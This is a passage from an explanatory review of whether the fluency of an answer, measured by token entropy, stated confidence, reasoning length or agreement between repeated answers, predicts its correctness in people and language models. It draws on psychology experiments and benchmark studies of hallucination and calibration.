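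Fluency can track truth through learned rules as well as through frequency. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The year in which *The Shining* came out is arbitrary, and a model can learn it only from text that states it. That 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic, and a model that has learned to compare decimals can get it right without having seen those two numbers together. Fluency can track the truth of systematic facts in this way, provided the model has learned the right rule.

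### Common misconceptions

The first link reverses when a false answer is more common than the true one. The psychologist Asher Koriat studied the human version of this problem in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008). He gave 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, deliberately including some that tend to mislead people. He timed their choices and asked how confident they were, then sorted the questions by how the group had answered. A clear majority was right on 35 questions and wrong on 13, and the other 57 had no clear majority.

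Ease and confidence track the answer that most people give, so they track the truth only where most people are right. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle. Koriat reported gammas, which convert to fluency validities. With speed of choice as the cue, validity was 0.63 on the questions that most students got right, 0.40 on those that most got wrong and 0.50 on the rest. Confidence followed the same pattern, at 0.74, 0.38 and 0.52.

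The students evidently couldn't tell which questions were misleading. They were more confident in their faster answers on all three kinds of question, and on the 13 misleading ones they were 69% confident on average but right only 23% of the time.

An older experiment by Koriat shows more clearly that consensus can do this even when people don't know the facts. He showed people pairs of opposites from languages they did not speak and asked which word had which meaning, for example whether *chou* or *mei* meant "beautiful" rather than "ugly". They guessed right 58% of the time, and their more confident guesses were right more often. He then repeated the test with many pairs that most people get wrong, and on those pairs the more confident guesses were wrong more often. Presumably people share a sense of what certain sounds suggest, and they feel surer when a word fits it. Koriat (2011) found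 the same pattern in perceptual comparisons, and Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar evidence from several other domains.

Agreement between repeated answers has the same weakness. Koriat's students answered every question twice. They were more likely to repeat a right answer than a wrong one on the questions that most of them got right, but more likely to repeat a wrong answer on the misleading questions.

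These results don't show how common misleading questions are, because Koriat looked for them. The validity of speed was only 0.52 over all 105 questions, but it would probably have been higher for a more ordinary set. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl give an example in which the choice of items mattered in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people judged that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. That judgment is wrong for R and seven other consonants but right for the remaining 14, so the easy answer would have been right 64% of the time for a consonant picked at random.

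Language models can learn misconceptions directly from their training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one set of runs, all the incorrect solutions followed the same false rule. When they made up 60% of the text, the model assigned the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs, a fluency validity of 0.28. When they made up 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs, a fluency validity of 0.10. These exact figures don't apply to commercial models, which are far larger and go through further training that can remove some well-known misconceptions.

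### Facts seen once or never

With an obscure fact, there may be no popular falsehood at all, but the truth is too rare for a model to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum error rate for such facts. Their result applies to base models, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training, and to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%,

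error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where

- s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once
- E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays
- N is the number of training examples
- δ is a measure of the model's miscalibration, usually small in base models

The idea behind the bound goes back to Alan Turing. When items are drawn from a large collection, the chance that the next one will be new can be estimated from the share of draws so far that produced items seen only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about a fifth of those that come up later will belong to people who never appeared in it. The model can only guess those birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

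With s at 0.20, a hundred million examples and no miscalibration, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, so at least 18% of the answers will be wrong. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 8% because the third term is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate barely above 20%, so for large training sets the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

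Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published a simpler version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often the statements repeated. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) went from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The singleton rate alone would suggest a steeper rise, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns also found a positive relationship between the singleton rate and false statements in larger language models that they trained further on short biographies.

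All of this concerns the base rate of errors, and fluency can still separate right answers from wrong ones whatever that rate is. A well-calibrated model would put a probability near 1 on Einstein's birthday and about 1/365 on any date for a stranger. In a domain with both famous and obscure people, the probability of the date would then be an excellent cue to whether it is correct. If everyone in the domain is obscure, all the dates are about equally improbable, a right answer is a lucky guess, and fluency validity should be near 0.5.

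Agreement between repeated answers should work in much the same way. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since the birthday is in autumn, but a user who saw them together would know not to trust any of them because they disagree.

### Answers that are all equally smooth

Reber and Unkelbach assumed equal fluency to simplify a formula, but the assumption may be close to true for a chatbot's finished prose. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave equally plausible titles. None gave the correct title or year. If a model writes well whether or not it can answer correctly, then every domain is like subject B when judged by text fluency.

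The same could happen to model fluency. After a base model has learned to imitate text, developers train it further to give useful answers, in a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing at this stage. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never scores higher by abstaining than by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

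"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure of its answer would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average by giving it, so it should say that it doesn't know.

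Their evidence that post-training harms a model's probabilities is two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4, an older model. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. But the charts show calibration, which can get worse without changing how the answers rank. Model fluency stops working as a sign of correctness only if training brings right and wrong answers to the same value or reverses their order. Theory alone can't settle whether post-training does this, so it has to be measured.

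### Do false answers scatter?

The best reason for optimism about fluency is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of the Great Pyramid, whose present height they put at 138.75 metres. People who get it wrong could say 123 metres, 124 metres or any other figure. Unless one wrong figure becomes established, people should encounter the true one most often.

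This can hold even if most sources are wrong. Suppose 40% of the documents that mention a date give the right one, and the other 60% are split evenly among 12 wrong dates. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the right date a probability of 0.40 and each wrong date 0.05, so the right answer would be the more fluent one in every pair of one right and one wrong answer. If all the mistaken documents gave the same wrong date, the model would give that date a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.40.

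Krestnikov's experiments include a close test of this. In every condition, half of the solutions in the training text were wrong, but the number of false rules behind them varied. With one false rule, the models assigned the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one in 47% of pairs. This rose to 79% with two rules and 90% with ten. But the correct solution's share of the total probability, counted against all the possible false solutions together, was 48% with either one or two rules, and lower with ten. The pairwise figure rose because the false solutions split their share of the probability between them, not because the models had become better at favouring the truth.

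Krestnikov treats this as a flaw in pairwise comparisons, because he wanted to know whether training gives models a preference for truth. For someone who uses fluency to choose between two answers, the split is a real advantage, the one Reber and Unkelbach describe, but it depends entirely on the errors differing from one another. When the errors were scattered, the largest of Krestnikov's main models also had a modest preference for truth beyond this. It put 59% of the probability on the correct solution, where matching the training frequencies would have given 50%. When the errors followed a single consistent false rule, the preference disappeared in all but one of his set-ups.

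How far errors scatter in real training text is hard to measure, but models often make similar mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and did the same for the AIME, a harder contest. On problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong answers on MATH, depending on the model, and 20% to 63% on the AIME.

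Selecting problems where the most common answer is wrong makes errors look more concentrated than they are in general. A comparison across models is better evidence, and it found that on 53% of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. Perhaps many solvers make the same few tempting mistakes on a mathematics problem, while people who get a pyramid's height wrong have no particular reason to choose the same wrong figure. If so, the argument from scatter works better for names, dates and measurements than for problems that require reasoning.

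### Which domains should be valid, uninformative or reversed

The theory makes different predictions for the model's own probabilities and for the quality of its prose:

| Domain | Model fluency | Text fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about both famous and obscure things | Valid | Near 0.5 |
| Facts about obscure things only | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| Problems with a rule that the model has learned well | Valid | Near 0.5 |
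| Problems with a tempting wrong method | Near 0.5 or reversed | Near 0.5 |
| Popular misconceptions, advertising and propaganda | Reversed | Near 0.5 |

The predictions for text fluency assume that the model writes equally well throughout. Older or weaker models may write worse where they are less accurate, and then text fluency would also carry some information about correctness.

As with misconceptions, fluency can mislead in advertising and propaganda because, as Reber and Unkelbach point out, advertisers and propagandists repeat claims for reasons other than their truth.

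New scientific hypotheses don't fit neatly into any row. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe a "frontier" of statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If half of these statements are true, a model that proposes them will produce, on average, one false claim for every discovery. The model's fluency may distinguish frontier statements from nonsense, but we have less reason to expect it to distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

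Fluency validity should seldom be reversed (below 0.5) across a whole subject. Suppose it is 0.80 on a subject's ordinary questions and 0.20 on those with a popular wrong answer, comparing answers only within the same question and weighting questions equally. If one question in ten has a popular wrong answer, validity for the subject is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. It would fall below 0.5 only if more than half the questions had a popular wrong answer, which is likely only in a narrow topic or a set of questions chosen to catch mistakes.

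A validity of 0.5 can also arise either because fluency carries no information on any of the questions or because it is a good guide on some and misleading on others. Koriat's 0.52 for speed partly reflects the second case, since it combined 0.63 on one group of questions with 0.40 on another. An evaluator who finds a figure near 0.5 should therefore try measuring validity separately on different parts of the domain before giving up on fluency.

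## Benchmark tests: token probability and correctness, subject by subject

The theory predicts that a model's fluency will track truth in some subjects and not in others. The most direct test is *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025), which measured the validity of one cue, the entropy of the answer token, in 14 subjects. Hertwig and colleagues had done roughly the same for human memory.

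### Fourteen subjects and four models

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions, most with ten options. The models were Microsoft's Phi-4, Mistral Small, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. All four models are now old, so the figures are more useful for showing how validity varies than for judging current models.

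Each model had to answer with the number of an option, which is only one or two tokens long. The researchers computed the entropy at that point and checked whether the answer was right. For each subject, they then calculated the AUROC, with low entropy counting as high fluency. Ties are rare, so these figures are practically fluency validities:

| Subject | Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
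|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 717 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Philosophy | 499 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Psychology | 798 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Chemistry | 1,132 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Health | 818 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Engineering | 969 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| History | 381 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
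| Mathematics | 1,351 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Law | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| All 14 subjects | about 12,000 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as biology, but not in subjects that depend on reasoning, such as mathematics. The two figures they give, 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics, are both from Phi-4. The conclusion also fits Mistral Small, whose figure for mathematics was 0.54, but not Qwen 72B, whose entropy predicted errors in mathematics as accurately as Phi-4's did in biology.

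Both models had a weaker subject than mathematics. Phi-4 did worst in law, where its entropy gave no information about whether its answers were correct, and Qwen 72B did worst in history, which is not usually considered a reasoning subject.

Fluency validity therefore depends on both the model and the subject. Some subject effects are shared, since biology ranked first or joint first for all four models. But the choice of model mattered more. Validity over all questions ranged from 0.52 to 0.77 across the four models, while Qwen 72B's validity ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across subjects. For comparison, validity in the memory experiments ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across five domains.

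Mistral Small's 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering means its less fluent answers were right slightly more often. The pattern is unlikely to be chance. If the model got between a quarter and three quarters of the 1,299 physics questions right, a useless cue would average 0.5, with a standard error below 0.02.

The reversal may still have more to do with answer format than with physics. Entropy is calculated over the whole vocabulary, so it also rises when a model is unsure whether to begin with a digit, a space or a word. A base model would be more prone to this uncertainty than an instruction-tuned one, but the paper calls its Mistral model instruction-tuned in one place and base in another.

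To separate knowledge from reasoning more finely, Sychev and colleagues used a larger Mistral model to label each question. It labelled about 90% of engineering questions as needing complex reasoning, compared with about half of philosophy questions. As the number of reasoning steps went from low to high, AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.53 for Phi-4, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Qwen 1.5B and from 0.79 to 0.73 for Qwen 72B.

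So the need for reasoning weakens the cue, but by much less than the difference between Phi-4 and Qwen 72B. Some weakening is unsurprising when a model has to name an option immediately, because its entropy can then reflect only how sure it is of a first guess.

The larger Mistral model also rated the difficulty of each question, but its ratings predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Qwen 72B's entropy therefore contained information about its own errors that the outside ratings lacked. Qwen 1.5B was the best calibrated of the four models, but another model's entropy ranked its answers most accurately. All four were overconfident when their entropy was low.

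### Why an 80-model study reached the opposite conclusion

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on the same benchmark and concluded that uncertainty estimates are more reliable in reasoning subjects than in knowledge subjects, with an average difference in AUROC of more than 10%. The two studies differ in how they grouped the subjects, in what they measured and in whether the models reasoned before answering.

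The grouping explains a good deal. Tao and colleagues counted mathematics, physics, biology and health as reasoning subjects, and law, philosophy, history and psychology as knowledge subjects. Biology, the best example of a knowledge subject in the first study, is a reasoning subject in the second. If we sort the first study's figures in the second study's way and take simple averages, most of the disagreement disappears:

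| Average AUROC of answer-token entropy | Phi-4 | Mistral Small | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, biology, health | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Law, philosophy, history, psychology | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics and physics only | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

For three of the four models, the "reasoning" subjects now score higher than the knowledge subjects. Biology and health account for most of this lead. If the reasoning group includes only mathematics and physics, the two groups differ by at most 0.02 for those three models, and the knowledge subjects score 0.08 higher for Mistral Small.

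The measures differ as well. Tao and colleagues took three from each response. One was token probability, averaged over everything the model wrote:

score = exp[(1/n) Σ ln p]

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token the model chose. The second was a confidence from 0 to 100 that the model stated. The third was hedging, meaning words such as "probably" and "might", which another language model converted into a confidence score. The researchers report that all three measures favour reasoning subjects, but their chart of individual subjects covers only hedging.

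Hedging and token probability can give very different results for the same answers. For an instruction-tuned Mistral Small, AUROC was 0.696 with hedging and 0.544 with token probability, close to the 0.52 that Sychev and colleagues found. A base version of a slightly later release scored 0.471 with token probability, which fits the suspicion that the reversed results came from a base model.

The hedging scores also need some caution. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, got only 25% of its answers right, yet its hedging had an AUROC of 0.763, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.748. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often failed to follow the instructions, and that the grading model gave low confidence scores to these malformed replies, most of which were wrong. In such cases the score reflects whether the model followed the format more than how much doubt it expressed about the answer.

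The remaining difference is that the 80-model study asked for a short step-by-step analysis before the answer. No one has published a subject-by-subject comparison of the same models with and without this step, but results for the whole benchmark suggest that it matters. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer either with a short analysis or after a long stretch of reasoning, called thinking. Tao and colleagues tested both, along with the base versions:

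| Qwen3 model | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained | AUROC, with thinking | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.713 | 0.546 | 0.579 |
| 1.7B | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.786 | 0.435 | 0.539 |
| 4B | 0.573 | 0.654 | 0.808 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| 8B | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.785 | 0.310 | 0.363 |
| 14B | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.809 | 0.270 | 0.292 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.733 | 0.791 | 0.253 | 0.269 |

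All the AUROC figures are for token probability, and thinking raised them in every model. It also raised accuracy, from 63% to 83% for the 14B model, so the two AUROC figures for each model describe different sets of errors. Thinking probably helps most with questions that need several steps, so it could well turn mathematics from a weak subject into a strong one, but this is a guess until someone measures the effect by subject.

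Post-training improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones in five of the six models in the table, and made almost no difference in the sixth. Calibration became worse in all six. Tao and colleagues describe post-training as improving both, but their figures for token probability don't show this. Base models often fail to keep to a requested format, which may have lowered their AUROC. The GPT-4 charts seemed to suggest that post-training ruins a model's probabilities, but nothing in these results suggests that it makes fluency useless as a cue.

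### Mathematics with written working

When a model writes out a solution, the score has to cover hundreds or thousands of tokens instead of one or two. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, answer each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark 20 times.

Mean token entropy was 0.177 nats for right answers and 0.371 nats for wrong ones (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Its AUROC was 0.746, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.731 to 0.760. The AUROC was lower for the highest entropy at any single token (0.677) and for the largest jump between neighbouring tokens (0.724).

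With twenty answers per question, we can check whether entropy only separates easy questions from hard ones. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 questions, and on 88% of these the wrong answers had higher average entropy. So entropy was also related to correctness among answers to the same question. The 88% figure compares averages, which removes much of the variation between single answers, so it is not a fluency validity of 0.88.

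Wrong answers had the highest entropy on questions that the model usually got right, and lower entropy on questions that it usually got wrong. Fluency was therefore a better indicator of occasional slips than of errors on problems that were too hard for the model.

This may explain a result that at first seems to contradict the 0.746. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the token entropy of the same model and of Qwen3-14B-Base on the 2024 AIME, a much harder contest. For both models, entropy fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions. This evidence is weaker than that from MATH500 because it consists of average curves and includes few correct solutions, since both models solve few AIME problems.

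Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to what they call silent divergence, in which a solution drifts from the correct answer while each step still follows plausibly from the last. They used GPT-5 to check wrong solutions from several models for signs of breakdown, including invented theorems, changes of topic and repetition. GPT-5 found such signs in more than half of the solutions. In one example, Qwen3-8B-Base was still restating the same algebraic identity at step 245. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop can become more fluent without getting closer to the answer.

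Results differ for models trained for long reasoning, which the models in the AIME comparison were not. *ERR+* (2026) found that in several such models, entropy fell more sharply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. *Think Just Enough* (2025) also distinguishes between models with and without reasoning training. It found no significant difference in entropy between the right and wrong answers of Llama 3.3 70B, a model without this training, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With so few questions, the test could have missed a weak relationship between entropy and correctness.

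The way an evaluator turns token probabilities into a score can matter as much as the model does. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on the same Llama 3.1 8B answers to the MATH500 problems. Log-likelihood, which uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, had an AUROC of 0.55. Self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible tokens are from being equal, had an AUROC of 0.76. An evaluator who tried only log-likelihood would have concluded that this model's fluency is almost no help in predicting whether its mathematics answers are correct.

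Log-likelihood did even worse on logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B three kinds, and all three had an AUROC below 0.5:

- 0.42 for zebra puzzles, which ask who lives where from a list of clues
- 0.38 for adding up the legs of a group of animals
- 0.46 for tracking the colours of a rotated cube

Self-certainty was close to chance in all three domains, at 0.48 to 0.51. So in these domains, one score looks reversed, while self-certainty looks uninformative.

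A confidence score can also depend on the length of the solution. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 solutions by a small reasoning model on two mathematics benchmarks. One widely used method averages token confidence over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and scores the solution by its lowest average. Longer solutions tend to have lower minimums and are more often wrong. Ranking solutions by length alone worked at least as well as ranking them by any confidence score in the study. Once the researchers removed the effect of length, the lowest-average score distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones no better than chance on either benchmark.

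Mean entropy over the whole solution, as in the MATH500 study, doesn't automatically fall as a solution gets longer. It could still be correlated with length, so an evaluator should check whether entropy helps predict correctness once the token count is known.

Choosing between several answers to one hard problem is even more difficult. For the 2024 AIME, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports an AUROC of only 0.522 for negative entropy on this task, compared with 0.692 for ranking whole questions. Self-certainty did better on both, with 0.623 and 0.749, but 0.623 is still a weak basis for picking the best of several solutions.

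The results also depend on where in the text the evaluator measures. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) interrupted models at several points in their reasoning and had them give a final answer eight times from each point. The answers varied less as the reasoning went on, and by the end they hardly varied, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of the answer token worked for Qwen 72B when it answered at once, but it may be of little use after a long chain of reasoning, because by then the text has already determined the answer.

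### Newer models and access to their probabilities

All of these measurements need the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Qwen or Llama, can read the full distribution at every step. For other models, access depends on what the company's API returns, which changes from version to version.

OpenAI's reasoning models have not returned token probabilities since o1-preview in 2024, according to a user's reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Some later GPT-5 models do return them, but only with reasoning switched off. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 this way, but getting an empty list after requesting output in a fixed structure. In a third, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returns the 20 most probable tokens at each position, again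 with reasoning off. These are users' observations, and OpenAI could change this at any time.

Switching reasoning off changed the Qwen3 models' AUROC by 0.06 to 0.21, so validity measured without reasoning can't be assumed to hold for the reasoning answers that most users see.

A list of 20 tokens is enough for a multiple-choice question with ten options, but for free text it leaves part of the entropy unknown. Suppose the 20 tokens have a total probability of 0.98, and the vocabulary contains another 100,000. The missing 0.02 could contribute up to 0.45 bits, if the model spread it evenly over those 100,000. That is substantial when the mean entropy of a fluent text is well below 1 bit.

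Access to token probabilities also varies at other companies. Tao and colleagues could not get any for Anthropic's Claude models or any valid ones for DeepSeek's. But Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, got the top 20 token probabilities for DeepSeek-v3.2 and ran the model on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. Entropy over the ten options averaged 0.845 nats for right answers and 1.567 for wrong ones; equal probabilities for all ten would give 2.303. The most probable option had an average probability of 0.554 when the answer was right and 0.249 when it was wrong.

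Sun then re-asked every question with an entropy above 0.8 or a top probability below 0.6, telling the model to discard its first answer and reason carefully. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0%. Re-asking every question gave 84.35%, so not re-asking the confident ones lost only about 39 correct answers out of 12,032. However, the thresholds were not very selective, since they flagged 61% of the questions when only 39% of the first answers were wrong. The results also pool all 14 subjects, so they don't show in which subjects entropy worked best.

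When no probabilities are available, one substitute is the confidence that a model states. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected it from 33 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and provides some of the most recent evidence by subject. The questions came from MMLU, the older and easier benchmark on which MMLU-Pro builds. There were 250 in each of six subject groups, and the prompt did not tell the models to reason first. The average AUROCs were:

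| Subject group | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The low figures for formal reasoning and science are closer to the conclusion of Sychev and colleagues than to that of the 80-model study. They also fit the idea that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness on reasoning questions when a model answers straight away. However, only the applied group differed reliably from the rest, and the differences among the other five groups could be due to chance.

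The applied group had both the lowest accuracy (83%) and the highest AUROC, so low accuracy doesn't explain the order. Results for single models are unstable because each model made few errors in each group (the median was 20). When Cacioli split the questions randomly in half, a model's pattern across subjects in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other, with a median correlation of 0.16. One large difference does seem real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, a gap that doesn't show in its overall AUROC of 0.712.

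The subject groups may not be coherent domains. If natural science were one, for example, models whose confidence is informative in one of its subjects should also tend to have informative confidence in the others. Cacioli found that results were no more closely correlated between subjects in the same group than between subjects in different groups (0.173 in both cases). The same problem underlies the dispute over whether biology counts as knowledge or reasoning. A subject label describes what a question is about, which may have little to do with why a model gets it wrong.

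Stated confidence also depends on how an evaluator asks for it. Twenty of the models had taken another test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Their scores on that test did not correlate with how well their numerical confidence worked on MMLU.

Errors in the software that records the answers can also distort the AUROC. The first version of the study gave OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530 because the program entered a default confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number in the reply, which happened on 980 of 1,500 questions. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.800 on the remaining 518 answers.

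### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Fluent mistakes occur even when validity is high. Qwen 72B's validity of 0.83 in biology means that the wrong answer had lower entropy than the right one in about one mixed pair in six. Some of these errors come from gaps in knowledge, as with the obscure birthdays in the theory of hallucination. Others occur on questions the model can answer correctly under different conditions.

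*HACK* (2025) looked at this second kind. The researchers first identified questions that a model had the knowledge to answer, then found prompts that led it to answer wrongly anyway. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Correct answers had higher certainty on average, but many had low certainty. A threshold strict enough to catch the confident errors would therefore also reject many correct answers.

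Whether a model "can answer" a question depends partly on how thoroughly the evaluator tests it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests each question in several wordings and separates errors that some wording corrects from errors that none of them corrects. Another wording might still correct an error in the second group, which would move it to the first. The distinction is still useful because rewording a question can reveal the first type of error even when the model's probabilities do not indicate a problem.

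*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates and tested them separately on the two facts needed to choose. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes chose wrongly even when they had both facts right. Models usually stated lower confidence in their wrong choices than in their right ones, but that confidence was often still high. For DeepSeek in a low-reasoning mode, confidence was almost the same for both.

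DeepSeek had both facts right for only 62% of its correct choices, so the rest may have come from luck or a shortcut that happened to work. This limits how well any measure of certainty can predict correctness, because a lucky guess counts as correct even though a good measure should give it low certainty.

Newer models make fewer confident errors. Their AUROC can improve because they answer more questions correctly or because they are less confident when wrong. Cacioli took the questions that an older model had got wrong with a stated confidence of at least 70 and gave them to its successor. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had missed with that level of confidence. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was hardly different from Gemma 3's. AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 mainly because most of the confident errors had disappeared. Gemma 4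 also made 32 new errors, with an average confidence of 91.

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered only 35% of the questions that Opus 4.1 had missed with high confidence, but its confidence in the answers that were still wrong fell from 89 to 81, and its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. Gemma 4 makes far fewer mistakes than its predecessor, but it makes them with just as much apparent confidence. A user who relies on confidence to spot mistakes therefore gains more from the change in Opus, whose remaining mistakes are easier to recognise.

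## Benchmark tests: length of reasoning and agreement between answers

The two measures of answer ease are length of reasoning and agreement between repeated answers. Neither requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable, or stated confidence, which depends on how an evaluator asks for it.

### Why count tokens instead of seconds

The length of a model's reasoning, counted in tokens, is the closest equivalent to the response times that psychologists record from people. Time in seconds is a poor measure because it also depends on the chip's speed and on how busy the servers are. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, so the same answer can take longer at a busy hour. These conditions don't affect the number of tokens, and each token takes a broadly similar amount of computation.

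In a 2025 study, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared people and reasoning models on seven types of problem. They timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. For both, arithmetic took the least work and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

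Measuring clock time can still reveal a large difference between right and wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions about oral surgery, *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* found that OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, took 0.2 seconds either way.

The match between reasoning length and human effort does not extend to every task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that at low, medium and high effort settings, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote more tokens for sums that involve carrying a digit, which also take people longer. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the same model's token counts tracked human response times even after controlling for question length. But *Pseudowords as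 probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found a positive relationship with human effort for o4-mini and no general one across models.

### Comparing different questions

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether answers with shorter reasoning are more often correct. These are some of their AUROCs for OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, with the probability of the whole text for comparison:

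| Questions | Length | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.810 | 0.844 |
| MedQA (medical examinations) | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance examinations) | 0.666 | 0.683 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many fields) | 0.616 | 0.625 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.728 | 0.744 |

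Length did almost as well as probability on every set. This may be partly because the probability of a text falls with each added token. Both cues were weakest on the graduate-level questions, and Devic and colleagues warn that length becomes less informative when a model gets most answers wrong.

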